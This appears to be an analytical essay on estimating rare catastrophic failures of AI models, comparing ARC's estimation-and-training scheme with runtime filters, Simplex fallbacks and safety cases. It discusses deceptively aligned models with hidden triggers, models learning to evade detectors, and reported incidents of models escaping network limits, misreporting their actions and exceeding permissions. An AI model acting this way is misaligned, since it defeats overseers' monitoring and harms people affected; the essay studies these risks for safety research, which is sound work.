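That estimate should be easier to get than ARC's. Redwood's classifier was small and ran in a single pass, and a tester can write examples that it is likely to miss. But the tester also needs a more reliable way than the filter to tell which accepted outputs are catastrophic. Redwood could ask people whether a character had been hurt. For plans that people can't assess, the tester would need something like ARC's slow detector, so the evidence for the filter could be no more reliable than that detector.

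### Safety cases with and without numbers

Engineers usually present this kind of evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a safety case begins by listing the events to avoid and how often each is tolerable.

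In aviation, the acceptable failure rate can be very small. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten conditions that could destroy the aircraft. If none of these conditions is to occur during the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of only about one in a billion per flight hour.

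Testers can't fly for billions of hours before certification to establish that rate, so the case for the software depends heavily on how engineers developed and checked it, and on the record of software built the same way. A rare-failure estimate could similarly provide evidence from inside M in place of tests that nobody can run.

AI companies' published standards are mostly in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since rewritten, took a similar approach to misalignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the policy, under which the company would develop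 "an affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels". The company judges how small a risk has to be to count as acceptable.

Legal requirements are starting to overlap with these commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that pose a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. According to OpenAI (2026), it explains how the company's practices align with the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with California's law on frontier models. The framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight.

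### Evidence before training continues

In 2026, OpenAI began to ask for evidence earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs first.

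An incident in September showed why monitoring a run isn't enough. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a big improvement, but a person or system still has to give the order, and by then the model is already running. A true runtime filter would have had to judge the network request before it went out.

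Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

OpenAI's proposals largely cover safeguards and who is responsible for them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would monitor agents' actions with high recall, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking. Tracking test recognition is particularly useful here because 3/n means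 very little if M behaves well only in tests. The guidelines cover training, not deployment, and the newspaper's account mentions no numerical failure probability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees and another before it reaches the public. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails.

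Using several layers of safeguards is sensible, but a reviewer can multiply their failure rates only if the failures are independent, and OpenAI's description of monitoring suggests that some are not. A model whose written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one whose reasoning omits it. The monitor's recall therefore depends partly on the model, and a model that becomes more deceptive could weaken two layers at once.

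The newest proposal is closer to the objector's view. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. The first threshold would require developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before they build a more powerful one. One numerical measure in the proposal is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But perplexity measures capability, and a very capable model could have almost any p.

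### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of what it found in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint notes that it also sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

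The model was, however, better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to combine this persistence with staying inside the limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

This supports ARC's point that release is a separate decision. OpenAI judged the model by its behaviour in tests and didn't treat monitoring as enough reason to release it anyway. But this only weakly supports estimating the probability of rare failures, because the faults were common enough for ordinary tests to find and weren't catastrophes in ARC's sense. None of these reports mentions a failure probability, and OpenAI didn't need one to see that the new model was worse than the old one. An estimate would be more useful for a successor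 that passed all the same tests.

### What a number would have to get right

Suppose a company's board did ask for an estimate of p, and would approve a release without a filter only if p were below one in 100 billion. The estimate would then have to be accurate in absolute terms, which is harder than telling a deceptive model from a benign one, where being off by a factor of a hundred might not matter.

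The input distribution causes much of the difficulty. A former ARC researcher gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property occurs in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about eight times in a trillion, and the model passes the board's test. But people who write extremely unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. If a tenth of the prompts with any one of these properties have all three, the true rate is two in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts would probably contain no such prompt, yet the model would fail about 20,000 times in a billion uses.

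No analysis of M's weights is guaranteed to reveal that correlation, because it's a fact about the people who use M. ARC responds that the estimate only has to reflect what M has learned about such correlations. Such an estimate may be enough to catch a model that is planning to exploit them, but not to tell a board how often catastrophes will happen. ARC's estimates therefore look better suited to detecting deception than to showing that a model meets a numerical threshold for release.

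## Using the estimate to train the model

Suppose a developer's estimate for the engineering assistant is alarmingly high. A filter may stop the catastrophes, but the assistant will go on suggesting them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes training the model to lower this estimate, so that it suggests fewer catastrophes.

### Searching for a distribution instead of an input

The usual way to remove rare failures is adversarial training. A red team looks for inputs that make M behave catastrophically, and the developer trains M on them until it behaves well. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons this can fail. Ordinary users may try things the red team never considered, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and M may behave well on inputs that look like tests. In each case, the red team finds no catastrophic input for the developer to train on.

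ARC's scheme asks the red team for a distribution instead. In the version that the Alignment Research Center set out in 2025, two processes run at the same time:

1. An attacker, which can be an algorithm, adjusts D to raise the estimated probability that M triggers C.
2. The developer adjusts M to lower the same estimate. M also has to stay useful, or it could get a perfect score by never suggesting anything.

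If this goes well, the attacker eventually can't find any D with a high estimate. In ARC's simpler version from 2024, D is a bell curve in many dimensions. The attacker chooses its averages and correlations to make the estimate as high as possible, and the developer then trains M to lower it.

Working with distributions helps because nobody has to know which inputs are dangerous. If D is just a list of a thousand inputs and M behaves well on all of them, its failure probability is exactly zero, which leaves nothing for training to reduce. A broader D includes inputs that nobody has run, so it can give catastrophic ones a small positive probability.

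ARC calls the scheme a fine starting point but an incomplete plan, because M might learn to produce catastrophic outputs that C doesn't detect, and estimating the probability by sampling would be far too slow.

### Three features at once

Suppose M suggests a fatal ventilation design whenever three of its internal features are active together. One is active if the project involves a toxic gas, another if the building will be crowded, and another if nobody is going to check the plans. Each is active on one project description in 1,000 from D. If they are independent, all three are active with probability

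10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

Suppose also that C always flags the fatal design and nothing else, and that the developer runs M on a million project descriptions. The chance that any of them triggers the failure is only about one in a thousand. Otherwise, C returns 0 every time, so M gets the same feedback as a harmless model would, and there are no detected failures to train on.

But each feature will have been active about 1,000 times, which is enough to measure its rate to within about 3%. A method that identifies how the features combine can multiply the three rates to get an estimate close to 10⁻⁹. This estimate is above zero, and it falls if training makes any feature active less often. For example, if the toxic gas feature becomes active on only one description in 10,000, the estimate falls to 10⁻¹⁰.

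The raw estimate is too small to train on directly, because removing all of it would improve the training score by only a billionth. The developer could use its logarithm instead:

log(p₁p₂p₃) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the rates of the three features. Halving any of them now improves the score by the same amount, however small the estimate already is. The drawback is that training would work just as hard to get from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³¹, so the developer should set a level below which further reductions don't count.

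How training lowers the estimate also matters. Making M detect toxic gases less often could lead to more unintentional mistakes, because M needs to detect them to do its job. A better change would be to remove the step that combines the three features into a decision to suggest the fatal design. This would barely affect M's performance on ordinary projects, since the features almost never occur together. But training can find this change only if the estimate depends on the whole calculation, from the features to C's output. Multiplying the three features' rates would give 10⁻⁹ both before and after the change.

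The assumption of independence creates a further problem. Training might make each feature rarer but also make the features more likely to occur together:

| | Rate of each feature | True rate of all three | Product estimate | Expected failures in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| After good training | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| After bad training | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² | 100 |

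In the bottom row, the estimate has fallen by a factor of 1,000 while the true rate has risen by a factor of 100. Another million test runs would have only about a one in ten chance of revealing this. The training objective doesn't favour the middle row over the bottom one, because both have the same estimate. In the discussion of the 2024 post, ARC acknowledged the general problem of telling whether estimates are reasonable, "especially when you train against them".

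### Which estimates would add something new

Whether this kind of training improves on a red team depends on how the developer makes the estimate. Importance sampling estimates the probability from failures it has found, so the developer has to stop M from failing on those inputs to lower the estimate. The Alignment Research Center describes this as "essentially just adversarial training". If the method finds no failures, the developer has nothing to train on.

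Hilton points out that a red team may stand in for a particular attacker who finds failures in a particular way, whereas a good importance sampler has to cover all kinds of failure broadly. Training on its samples could therefore fix a wider range of failures than training on a red team's findings, but it still can't fix a failure if no one can find an input that causes it.

Activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so ARC thinks it could be a new way to make rare events rarer. In the earlier bell-curve example, increasing the target token's average shortfall from 10 to 11 would lower the estimate from about three in ten million to about two in a hundred million. Every ordinary run helps raise the average, even though the target token never appears. The estimate changes smoothly as M's weights change, so the developer can lower it with gradient descent, the standard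 method of training a network by many small adjustments.

However, a model that outputs the target token only in 2032 may do so through a separate mechanism that is inactive on every ordinary run. Training could then increase the average shortfall on those runs without changing the mechanism. Training could remove the mechanism only if the estimate depended on it, and an estimate made by fitting a bell curve to M's final scores doesn't.

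A related technique, latent adversarial training, searches for small changes to M's activations that would cause bad behaviour, then trains M to behave well despite them. Because it doesn't require an input that produces the changed activations, developers can already use it to train against failures that no red team has triggered, though some of the changed activations may be ones that no input could produce. ARC relates the technique to modelling M's activations as those recorded on real runs plus random noise.

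### Training on blocked outputs

The objector can answer that a filter helps with training too. Whenever C blocks an output, the developer gets an example of a catastrophe that M would have caused and the input that led to it. In the standard example, where p is one in ten million, the first block should come after about ten million outputs. The developer can then train M on that example instead of waiting for the other 99. The example also comes from real use rather than from D, so nobody had to guess the trigger.

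I think this is a strong answer for failures that occur one at a time, since it means a filter doesn't have to leave M's tendencies unchanged. ARC's side accepted that monitoring allows this kind of training, but replied that there might be no safe fallback action during the training. The critic agreed that removing the failures beforehand would be very useful if the developer lacked the time or resources to retrain M during deployment.

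The timing matters a lot for a deceptively aligned model. Suppose M produces its billion outputs evenly over a year, about 2.7 million a day, and attempts a catastrophe in every output once it infers that the year is 2032. Until then, the filter's log contains nothing to train on. After that, the developer gets the first example within seconds, but if retraining takes a day, C, which has a recall of 0.9999, will miss around 270 catastrophes in the meantime. The developer could switch M off instead, if the people and systems that rely on it can do without it.

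Blocked outputs are also scarce when C is weak. In the earlier example of a detector that catches one catastrophe in a million, the filter would probably block nothing in a billion outputs, but the developer could still train the model to lower the estimate, if the estimate were good enough. Training on the estimate has its clearest advantage over training on the filter's log in this case.

### Learning to avoid the detector

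But M can lower the estimate without becoming safer. In the same discussion, the critic asked whether a detector that isn't robust enough for training on its verdicts would be robust enough for training on the estimate. ARC's side agreed that C would have to be reasonably robust. Its remark that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough was part of this reply.

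Suppose M attempts a catastrophe once in 10,000 outputs, using plans that C recognises half the time. The probability that an output triggers C is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If training leads M to switch to plans that C recognises one time in a million, this probability falls 500,000-fold, to 10⁻¹⁰, even though M attempts catastrophes as often as before.

If one in a million is the lowest recall for any plan, M can't lower the probability further by switching plans again. To get it down to 10⁻¹², M has to attempt one-hundredth as many catastrophes. So a weak detector could be good enough for training, given accurate estimates and very rare false alarms. But if there is even one catastrophic plan that C never detects, M can switch to that plan and lower the estimate without attempting fewer catastrophes.

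The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to prevent this by changing M's training objective. The anomaly detector A flags outputs that C approves for an unusual reason. ARC would train M to minimise the probability that either C or A raises an alarm, and would adjust D to maximise that probability. M would then have to make C approve its outputs for the usual reason, which is presumably that they are harmless.

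### Waiting for 2032

The scheme also needs a D that assigns some probability to M's trigger. Hilton explains how this could work for the model whose trigger is the year 2032. Suppose M treats the year as 2032 only if the news articles in its input include a convincing president, new phone and price for bread. The testers draw each detail at random from its own list of 1,000 possibilities. If only one item on each list is convincing, all three details are right in one input in a billion, the same rate as in the ventilation example.

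In Hilton's version, three neurons each check for one such detail. The estimation method uses M's internals to determine that the bad behaviour would follow if all three fired, without having to find what would make each one fire. Training can then remove the behaviour.

An audience member asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger, since the trigger might be as hard to predict as humans' taste for ice cream. Hilton pointed to the randomised details, which help if the testers know roughly what M checks. They don't help if the list of presidents leaves out the one that M's check requires. M might also check whether the articles agree with each other, and details that the testers draw independently usually won't agree.

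Another person asked why the probability of failure on an ordinary distribution should have any bearing on what happens under a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training needs plausible situations to train on, though he wasn't sure this was a very good answer. It does at least show that ARC's scheme is no worse off here than ordinary red-teaming, because its attacker only has to guess a distribution that includes the trigger, while a red team has to guess the trigger exactly.

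### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Randomising doesn't work for Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. M can check the factors by multiplying them, so a wrong pair won't fool it. If testers insert random numbers of the right length, the chance of hitting a factor is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate would be far below C's false-alarm rate, so a former ARC researcher expects the noise to hide the training signal. Training then wouldn't remove M's plan to misbehave once somebody factored the number.

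The Alignment Research Center therefore wants D to be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton gives the example of all inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Finding such an input may be infeasible, but the description defines the distribution precisely.

For RSA-2048, the attacker could define D as prompts containing two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. Nobody can write such a prompt today. But if the estimator works out that M multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, it could conclude that M acts catastrophically on every input from D, because the definition of D guarantees that the comparison succeeds. The estimate would then be close to 1 instead of 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the developer could train M to ignore the comparison.

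This would be a big advantage over red-teaming, and over training on blocked outputs, which can't start until someone has factored the number. But the idea is only a sketch, and the former researcher knows of no proposed solution to the general problem. The attacker also has to come up with the right definition, since M could use a different cryptographic puzzle or, as the Alignment Research Center suggests, a prediction about the future based on "arcane sociological principles".

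ARC hopes to understand the input distribution as well as M does. If M knows that it will eventually see some input on which it plans to act, that knowledge should affect the estimate. The former researcher spent a year at ARC and still can't explain what it means to know as much as the training process does about such a probability. Extracting a probability that M explicitly uses in its planning is a clearer goal. But this is a form of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when it would otherwise withhold it. ARC was already working on that problem before it turned to estimating rare failures.

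### Where D went

According to the 2026 essay that compared such models to trojans, ARC's mathematics leaves out the problem of D. In ARC's scheme, the attacker keeps changing D to find M's triggers, but in the formal statement of the matching sampling principle, the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, so there is no D to change.

The Alignment Research Center's partial answer is to include a generator, such as a network that turns random bits into realistic prompts, in the network that the estimator analyses. Uniform bits then produce whatever distribution the generator defines. According to the essay, however, this only moves the problem to the generator, because nothing in the formal statement directs it towards the inputs M will see after release or those on which M would fail.

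I think ARC's answer deals with part of the criticism. The principle is supposed to hold for every network, including one with an attacker's generator attached, as long as the estimator has a good explanation of the combined network. The formal statement doesn't have to specify D if the training scheme does. But any explanation ARC builds while training M would then have to cover every generator the attacker tries, and ARC would have to update it as both the generator and M change.

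It would be simpler to describe each D in the context, the second input that ARC added to the principle, without changing M or its explanation, but the principle calls for accuracy only on average over random contexts. The attacker doesn't choose at random but looks for the D with the highest estimate, which may be much too high. The developer changes M in whatever way lowers the estimate, including ways that make it too low. ARC says that requiring accuracy on every possible context would be asking too much.

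The essay suggests avoiding the question of probability. A careful programmer would delete a line of code that erases the disk even if the program never reaches it, because a later change might make it run. Similarly, a good enough explanation of M might let a developer find a catastrophic mechanism and edit the weights to remove it, without finding a D that triggers it. This is promising if M has a separate mechanism for the catastrophe, but less so if M would plan a catastrophe using the same abilities it uses to design bridges, because then there may be no separate part to delete.

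### A number to push down

The former ARC researcher still thinks training is a more promising use of the estimates than treating them as real probabilities. For training, D only has to bring out the bad behaviour, so it doesn't have to resemble the inputs M will receive. The estimate can also be wrong by a large factor, as long as lowering it makes the behaviour rarer. The researcher thinks experiments with much simpler tools than those ARC has in mind could already be useful.

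The researcher is much less optimistic about ARC's full plan, and mainly doubts that good estimates are possible. Even with good estimates, the attacker has to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and predict that M might misbehave somewhere in it without being able to give an example. The estimate also has to stay reliable while training pushes it down, and the product estimate in the ventilation example might not.

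A solution meant to hold in the worst case would eventually need estimates that can be taken as actual probabilities of failure. If training lowers the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the developer may have good reason to think that M has improved, but can't conclude that it will fail only once in a trillion outputs.

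## Actions that cannot be undone and situations with no safe fallback

In a footnote to its 2024 post on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center gives a reason besides expense for not relying on a filter: filtering M's outputs in a high-stakes situation could itself be catastrophic "if there is no safe fall-back action". This problem is easily confused with two others. Some actions can't be undone, so a single miss is final, and the alarm may come after the harm. The three problems need separate treatment because a filter's effectiveness differs greatly among them.

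### One miss is enough

Suppose a filter guards an assistant that sometimes deletes the wrong file. When the filter misses a bad deletion, the user complains, and the developer restores the file from a backup and adds the case to the filter's training data. If the filter has ten blind spots, the developer can find them all after roughly ten wrong deletions. With a doomsday device, the first blind spot M hits causes a catastrophe, which leaves no chance to find the others. The developer can still train the filter on outputs it blocks, but those are outputs the filter already recognised as dangerous.

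A filter against irreversible actions needs very high recall from its first day. But irreversibility is, if anything, a reason to use a filter, because it checks actions before they happen, whereas estimating the probability of failure doesn't stop any actions.

Developers can also make some actions reversible. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of computer systems whose failure can have serious consequences, describes backward error recovery, which replaces a damaged state with an earlier saved one. Databases similarly undo a transaction's changes if it fails. Reversibility could give a deliberative detector the time it needs. For example, M's changes to a design could stay in draft for a day while C examines them. But this only works while the consequences stay inside the computer, because restoring a saved state can't reverse something like a chemical spill in a river.

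### When stopping is the dangerous option

Blocking a chat reply usually delays the user only a little, but if a filter blocks a command to an aircraft 50 metres above the runway, the aircraft is still flying, and doing nothing may be the worst choice.

Safety engineers have long distinguished systems that can stop safely from systems that must keep working. According to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, railway signals of the late nineteenth century showed "stop" if a wire broke. Rushby describes a protection program that checks several measurements in a nuclear reactor and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations are out of range. If the program starts by marking every measurement as normal and then stalls halfway, it can miss a reason to shut down. A safer program starts by marking every measurement as out of range and clears each one after checking it. If this program stalls, the plant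 loses production, but nobody gets hurt.

Aircraft flight control is Rushby's standard example of a system with no safe alternative to normal service. Engineers write requirements for such systems in forms like "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", which means the system must keep working fully after each of the first two failures and at least reach a safe state after the third. Kopetz (2013) points out in *Introduction to Deterministic Networks* that a fly-by-wire aircraft has no mechanical or hydraulic link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Without that backup, the system as a whole must be more reliable than any of its components.

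False alarms are much more serious in a system like this. Let h be the probability that a block itself causes a catastrophe. With the filter on, the expected number of catastrophes in N outputs is

N · [p(1 − r) + h(rp + f(1 − p))].

The first term counts the catastrophes C misses. The second counts the blocks that end in catastrophe, whether the alarm was true or false. The table is for a filter with a recall of 0.9999 and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, assuming that one block in 1,000 ends in catastrophe.

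| Failure probability p | Catastrophes in a billion outputs, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | about 1,100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | about 1,000 |

The filter makes the worst model much safer but the other two more dangerous. It does more good than harm only if p is above about f · h, which here is one in a million, so a developer needs to know roughly what p is before deciding whether to switch the filter on. When blocking is harmless, the developer can make this decision without estimating p, because adding a filter can't cause a catastrophe.

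The objector can reply that h isn't fixed. A developer who builds a better fallback can make it as small as necessary.

### A simpler controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to build that fallback. A complex, unverified controller runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when there is danger. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe it as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without stopping the machinery. They define a fail-safe system as one whose faults lead to failures that do no damage, and they add a safety controller for systems that aren't fail-safe.

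Sha and colleagues sort the states of the physical system into three groups. Operational states are the ones the system needs to do its job, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states are all the others. The complex controller communicates with the rest of the system only through the safety controller, which can keep the physical system in a safe operational state. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted any bugs they liked into the control software. Sha and colleagues report that the bugs couldn't make the control worse.

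Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose you have a fast sorting program that you can't verify and a slow one that you can. You run the fast one and check that its output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, you use the slow one.

Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might leave the machine outside its stability margin. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. It has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller can handle while the main one is in control.

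A Simplex monitor only has to determine whether the backup could still recover after an action, whereas C has to determine whether the action would lead to catastrophe. The Simplex check can be very quick. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a Simplex system for mobile robots in which the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The drawback is that the main controller may only go where engineers have certified that the backup can recover.

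The backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* explains in its 2026 account of Simplex. It doesn't have to be good at the main controller's job. A self-driving car's backup might do nothing except pull over.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that strongly supports the objector. In their setup, a gate works out a set of permitted actions at each step. If the model proposes anything outside the set, a certified fallback takes over, and the model has no other way to act. The probability of a violation during the whole run is at most the sum of the gate's error probabilities at each step, plus the probability that the certificate for the design is wrong. This bound doesn't include the model's own failure probability,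 and it holds even if somebody replaces the model halfway through with one that is trying to do harm and can see the gate's mistakes. A developer who can meet these conditions doesn't need a rare-failure estimate to prevent catastrophes, even if stopping outright would be deadly.

However, these conditions are demanding, and an ordinary catastrophe detector doesn't meet them. C judges M's outputs one at a time, which is a problem if M can try again after being blocked. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, its errors are independent, and the model proposes only unsafe actions. Wan and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one getting through is 40% within ten tries and 92% within 50. Even with a recall of 0.9999, the chance is about 10% over a thousand tries. Redwood's injury filter relied on retries, which is fine for stories, but retries give a model that keeps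 attempting unsafe actions more chances to get past the filter.

The model's failure probability also matters if any actions can bypass the gate. If one action in 1,000 takes effect unchecked, about one in 1,000 of M's attempted catastrophes gets through, however good the gate is.

It is also unclear what could serve as a Simplex backup for the engineering assistant. *GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to engineering work. Learned agents make proposals, validated solvers and other trusted algorithms form the verified tier, and a rules engine selects between them. This suits questions a validated solver can answer, such as whether a beam will hold, but no solver can determine whether a project is a disguised weapon.

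### What an assistant does after a block

Chat assistants have simpler fallbacks. The filter that Sharma and colleagues built for Anthropic cuts off the answer. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it also let users continue an interrupted conversation with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered less of a risk for helping someone with weapons.

Handing over to an older model is somewhat like Simplex, except that nobody has verified the older model. The handover is a reasonable defense against misuse, because a less capable model is less useful for building a weapon. It protects much less against a flaw that both models share, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that correlated faults are common in learned components.

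These fallbacks are also safe only if stopping the assistant does no harm. That is a reasonable assumption for conversation but less so for an agent that carries out tasks. If a filter halts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, doctors may be unable to find half the records. A safe fallback would have to finish or reverse the move, and the developer would have to prepare it for that task.

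### A blocker for Atari games

Fallback actions can also be learned. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent game-playing agents from causing a single catastrophe, even while they were learning. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

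For the first four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down version of the game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Saunders and colleagues then trained a small neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, including the choice of substitute. They set its threshold to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours, and under the design it is never removed.

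In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe without stopping the agent from learning to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering it.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where it cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, so it had an incentive to get past the Blocker. An early version of the Blocker worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait for its pursuer, the Coyote, in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The agent found this gap by random exploration and wasn't deceptively aligned.

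The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. They could do this only because the deaths were harmless, and real catastrophes would have left them no chance to retrain it.

The experiment was also easier because Saunders and colleagues used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can still avert just before they happen. For example, a paddle approaching the bottom of the screen can always move back up. They left out outcomes such as losing a point in Pong, which may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier and may be unavoidable by the last few frames.

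Researchers have since automated more of the supervisor's work. In related research on robots that learn by trial and error, most systems still rely on a person to watch, decide when to step in and correct the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives these jobs to a learned agent, though a person can take over as a last resort.

### When the alarm comes after the harm

If C is slow, a developer can let M's actions go ahead and have C check them in the background. This shortens a bad run but can't prevent the run's first action.

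A correct finding can come too late to prevent harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A filter that judged each action before it took effect might have stopped the attack, but a finding on 20 July could help only with the repairs and with later models.

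An alarm can also be late even when C checks every step on time, if the danger lies only in the combination of steps. Suppose M designs a chemical plant in 200 steps that are each routine but dangerous together. Rushby describes how a fault can leave a hidden error that persists through many later states of a system before anything visibly fails. By then, the failure may have been inevitable for some time.

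Safety engineers deal with this by preventing hazards, the conditions that can lead to an accident, instead of waiting to prevent the accident itself. In Rushby's example, an air traffic control system can't guarantee that pilots will see each other, so its job is to stop aircraft from getting closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

A runtime filter can work the same way. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that vehicle filters mostly check local matters, such as whether the vehicle will avoid collisions and stay on the road. The filter it proposes checks whether a high-level command would still leave the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

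This approach works if the early steps give something away. Suppose M orders a pump, and the order looks exactly the same whether the pump is for a water plant or for sabotage. Wan and colleagues prove that no gate can then be both safe and useful. In simplified form, their result is

a + b + δ ≥ 1,

where a is the chance that the gate permits an action when it is unsafe, b is the chance that it refuses the same action when it is safe, and δ measures how well the gate's evidence distinguishes the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0 and the gate permits only 1% of the sabotage orders, it must refuse at least 99% of the innocent ones. A cleverer detector doesn't help unless it can obtain better evidence. The developer can instead permit only actions that are safe in both situations, or design the system so that the unsafe situation can't arise.

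An estimate made in advance has an advantage here, because C can examine a complete simulated run, including all 200 steps and the finished plant, before M takes any real action. The objector can get part of this advantage by making M write out its whole plan before it starts, so that the filter can check everything at once. But this doesn't work if M has to decide later steps based on what it learns along the way. The simulated run also has a limitation, since it is informative only if M behaves in it as it would in the real plant.

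### Deciding which jobs to give the model

If blocking is unsafe or comes too late, M's failure probability has to be low, because nothing else will stop the harm. Suppose a company wants M to control machinery that makes ten million manoeuvres a year, and will accept an expected 0.01 catastrophes a year. If no filter can act in time, p, the probability that M fails catastrophically on a given manoeuvre, must be at most one in a billion. If M instead advises a human operator on the same number of manoeuvres, with a safe fallback and a filter that has a recall of 0.9999, p can be as high as one in 100,000 for the same expected number of catastrophes. If the company accurately estimates p at one in ten million, it can use M as an adviser but not to control the machinery.

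The filter's log can't easily replace this estimate. The company could let M work as an adviser for a year and count the alarms. But even if C would have caught every catastrophe, ten million suggestions without an alarm would show only that p is below about three in ten million, with 95% confidence, and the job of controller requires a bound 300 times lower.

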